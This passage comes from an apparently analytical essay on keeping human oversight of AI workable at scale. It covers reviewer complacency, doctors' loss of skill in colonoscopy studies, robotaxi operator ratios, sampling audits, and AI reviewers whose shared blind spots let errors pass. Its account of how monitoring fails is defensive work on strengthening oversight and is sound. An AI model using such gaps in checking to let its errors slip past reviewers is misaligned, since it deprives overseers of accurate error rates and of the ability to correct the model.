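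Less careful checking increases delivered errors only if the AI hasn't improved enough to compensate. An AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, with reviewers who catch 90% of its errors, delivers a 0.5% error rate. If a better AI is wrong in 1% of cases and its reviewers stop checking, the rate doubles to 1%. But if the better AI is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, users are better off even with no checking. An employer might reasonably prefer a less reliable AI, as Bastani and Cachon suggest, but only when the better one is still wrong often enough that less careful checking would let more errors through overall.

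### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become less able to do the work themselves, which would make it harder for them to recognise the AI's errors or take over when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent through practice, and that the AI now does the work that used to give them that practice.

The best-known evidence comes from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors at four centres found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

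The drop is large for such experienced doctors, and critics doubt that the AI caused all of it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. Allan Tucker adds that the department went through other major changes during the study. The patients examined without AI after it arrived may also have differed from those examined before. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for proper trials.

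A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
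| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice over about 17 months, which could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced group, the data are compatible with a fall of about five points, almost as large as the Polish one.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade after people stop using the AI. If so, doctors could recover their skills after a few weeks without it, but a sudden failure of the AI would still leave them working unaided when their skills were weakest. A long-term study of doctors who alternated between working with and without AI also found no evidence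 of lost skill, though *Reply to Henry and East*, a response from the researchers, urges caution because the AI's direct effects are hard to separate from any skill that doctors gained by using it.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to treating every such change as a loss. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to examining the whole bowel or choosing a treatment. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off.

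How much of this practice people need is very uncertain. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people keep their skill by working cases themselves and learning from those the AI gets wrong. The share of cases they must work is:

**share = forgetting ÷ (forgetting + learning × AI's failure rate)**

If the learning rate is ten times the forgetting rate, people must handle half of all cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. In the second case, an employer would save little labour by using the AI. But this result assumes that people learn nothing from checking correct outputs. If they learned half as much from those as from failures, the 91% would fall to about 17%. The more reliable AI would still require more practice, but the difference would be small.

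### Staffing rules, sampling and severe cases

Regulators can prevent a shortage of staff by requiring a fixed number of staff per machine. In 2023, China issued guidelines under which one remote inspector could oversee at most three driverless taxis, according to China Daily. Human Progress reports that China has since loosened this requirement and that the robotaxi company Pony.ai had one operator per 20 vehicles by early 2025. Cruise had one operator per 15 to 20 vehicles in 2023, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

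These ratios aren't strictly comparable with Waymo's one to 43. China required inspectors who could take over the driving, while Waymo's agents only give advice. Waymo's figure also counts its whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging.

Under the old Chinese rule, the 829 Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout would have needed at least 277 people, about four times the number Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. That many people would probably have prevented most of the backlog. But the rule would also have required them on every quiet night, and a company could not reduce its staff by making its cars need less help. The rule also doesn't address how well the staff do their work. A better rule would set a maximum waiting time and require the company to show in a drill that it could meet the limit if half of its cars in a city requested help at once.

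Reviewing a random sample takes much less work at scale, because the sample size needed for a given precision hardly depends on the number of cases. If auditors check 400 outputs and find 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%, whether the AI produced 10,000 outputs or ten million. A larger deployment does need more samples if it covers more varied work, since an average across 15 cities, for example, could hide a serious problem in one.

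Auditing a sample of an AI's cases can estimate its error rate, but it corrects few of the errors. If an AI makes 5,000 errors in a million cases, an audit of 400 cases will find about two. The rest reach users, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for prescriptions.

A company can instead reserve human review for actions where a mistake would be severe or hard to undo, such as sending a large payment or deleting a database. If these make up 1% of an agent's actions, people have 99% fewer actions to review. They may also check more carefully than if they had to approve hundreds of harmless steps. The workload still grows with use, but from a much lower base.

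Deciding in advance which actions are severe is difficult. An agent that chooses the wrong database for a sales report has done nothing irreversible, and no rule about payments or deletions would stop it, but the mistake causes harm when somebody later uses the report to decide to close a shop. Small errors can also add up. If an AI overcharges 100,000 customers by $5 each, the total is $500,000, even though no single charge would have seemed worth checking.

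### AI reviewers

If AI does more of the work, people's ability to check it becomes the bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automated work becomes cheap, economic value will shift towards verification and accountability. One response is to have another AI do the checking. A company can run as many copies as it needs, and they won't check less thoroughly after a thousand correct outputs.

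But two models may make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from similar data or rely on the same misleading source. In the clinical benchmark, 12 of 16 systems gave the same wrong answer about a patient with fluid in the abdomen. Any of those 12 might well have approved another's answer if it had reviewed it.

Take an imaginary model that is wrong in 5% of cases and an AI reviewer that catches 90% of the errors it is able to recognise. In the second column, the reviewer shares the model's misunderstanding in 40% of the errors and catches none of those:

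| Per million outputs | No shared errors | 40% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the first model | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Shared errors, all missed | 0 | 20,000 |
| Other errors missed | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors that reach users | 5,000 | 23,000 |

If the company measured the catch rate only with planted errors that the reviewer could recognise, it would get 90% in both cases and expect 5,000 errors to reach users, when the true number could be 23,000. The AI reviewer's catch rate is therefore a new hidden rate, which the company has to measure on the first model's real errors.

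Adding a second AI reviewer with the same blind spots would hardly help. Even if it caught 90% of the 3,000 errors outside those blind spots, 20,300 errors would still reach users. A reviewer trained on different data or given different evidence would help more. So would ordinary software that checks a specific fact, such as whether the numbers in an invoice add up.

People can find shared errors by auditing a random sample of the outputs that the AI reviewer approved. They would expect to find about five errors in a sample of 1,000 in the first case and 24 in the second, so even a modest audit would reveal the difference. If they checked only the outputs that the reviewer flagged, they would see none of the shared errors.

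AI reviewers also create work for people by raising false alarms. If this one wrongly flagged 2% of correct outputs, it would raise 19,000 false alarms per million outputs, in addition to the 27,000 real errors it would flag in the second case. At three minutes each, people would need 2,300 hours to check all the flagged outputs, compared with 50,000 hours to review everything, but tenfold growth in use would still mean ten times as many flagged outputs.

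### When audits may be enough

In some deployments, the need for human work has fallen quickly. Woowa Brothers' robots now need about an eighth as many remote interventions per delivery as in February 2025. Unless deliveries have grown more than eightfold, total interventions have fallen too. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings without worsening the main outcome, so the same staff could screen about 1.8 times as many women.

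A company's intervention rate may stay stable because human advice is cheap and useful, even when its software could manage with less. Gizmodo reports that Vogt wrote in 2023 that Cruise's cars received help so little of the time that reducing it much further wouldn't save much money.

A company that has measured the unassisted error rate well can also calculate whether routine review is still worth its cost. Suppose an AI handles a million cases a year and is wrong in 0.1% of them, reviewers catch 70% of its errors, and each review costs $2. Reviewing everything costs $2 million and prevents 700 errors, or about $2,860 per error prevented. That would be worth paying if a typical error cost $10,000 to put right, but not if it cost $50.

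For the $50 errors, a random audit of 4,000 cases would probably be enough. At $10 per careful check, it would cost $40,000 and find about four errors. The true error rate could plausibly be from 0.03% to 0.26%. Even at 0.26%, full review would prevent only about $91,000 of harm. For the $10,000 errors, the company should keep reviewing cases, perhaps starting with those most likely to be wrong.

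A company that relies on audits should also decide in advance how many errors would make it restore routine review, and keep enough trained people to do so. YouTube could bring moderators back within months of sending them home in 2020, but a hospital whose radiologists had not read scans for ten years would have nobody practiced enough to resume the work.
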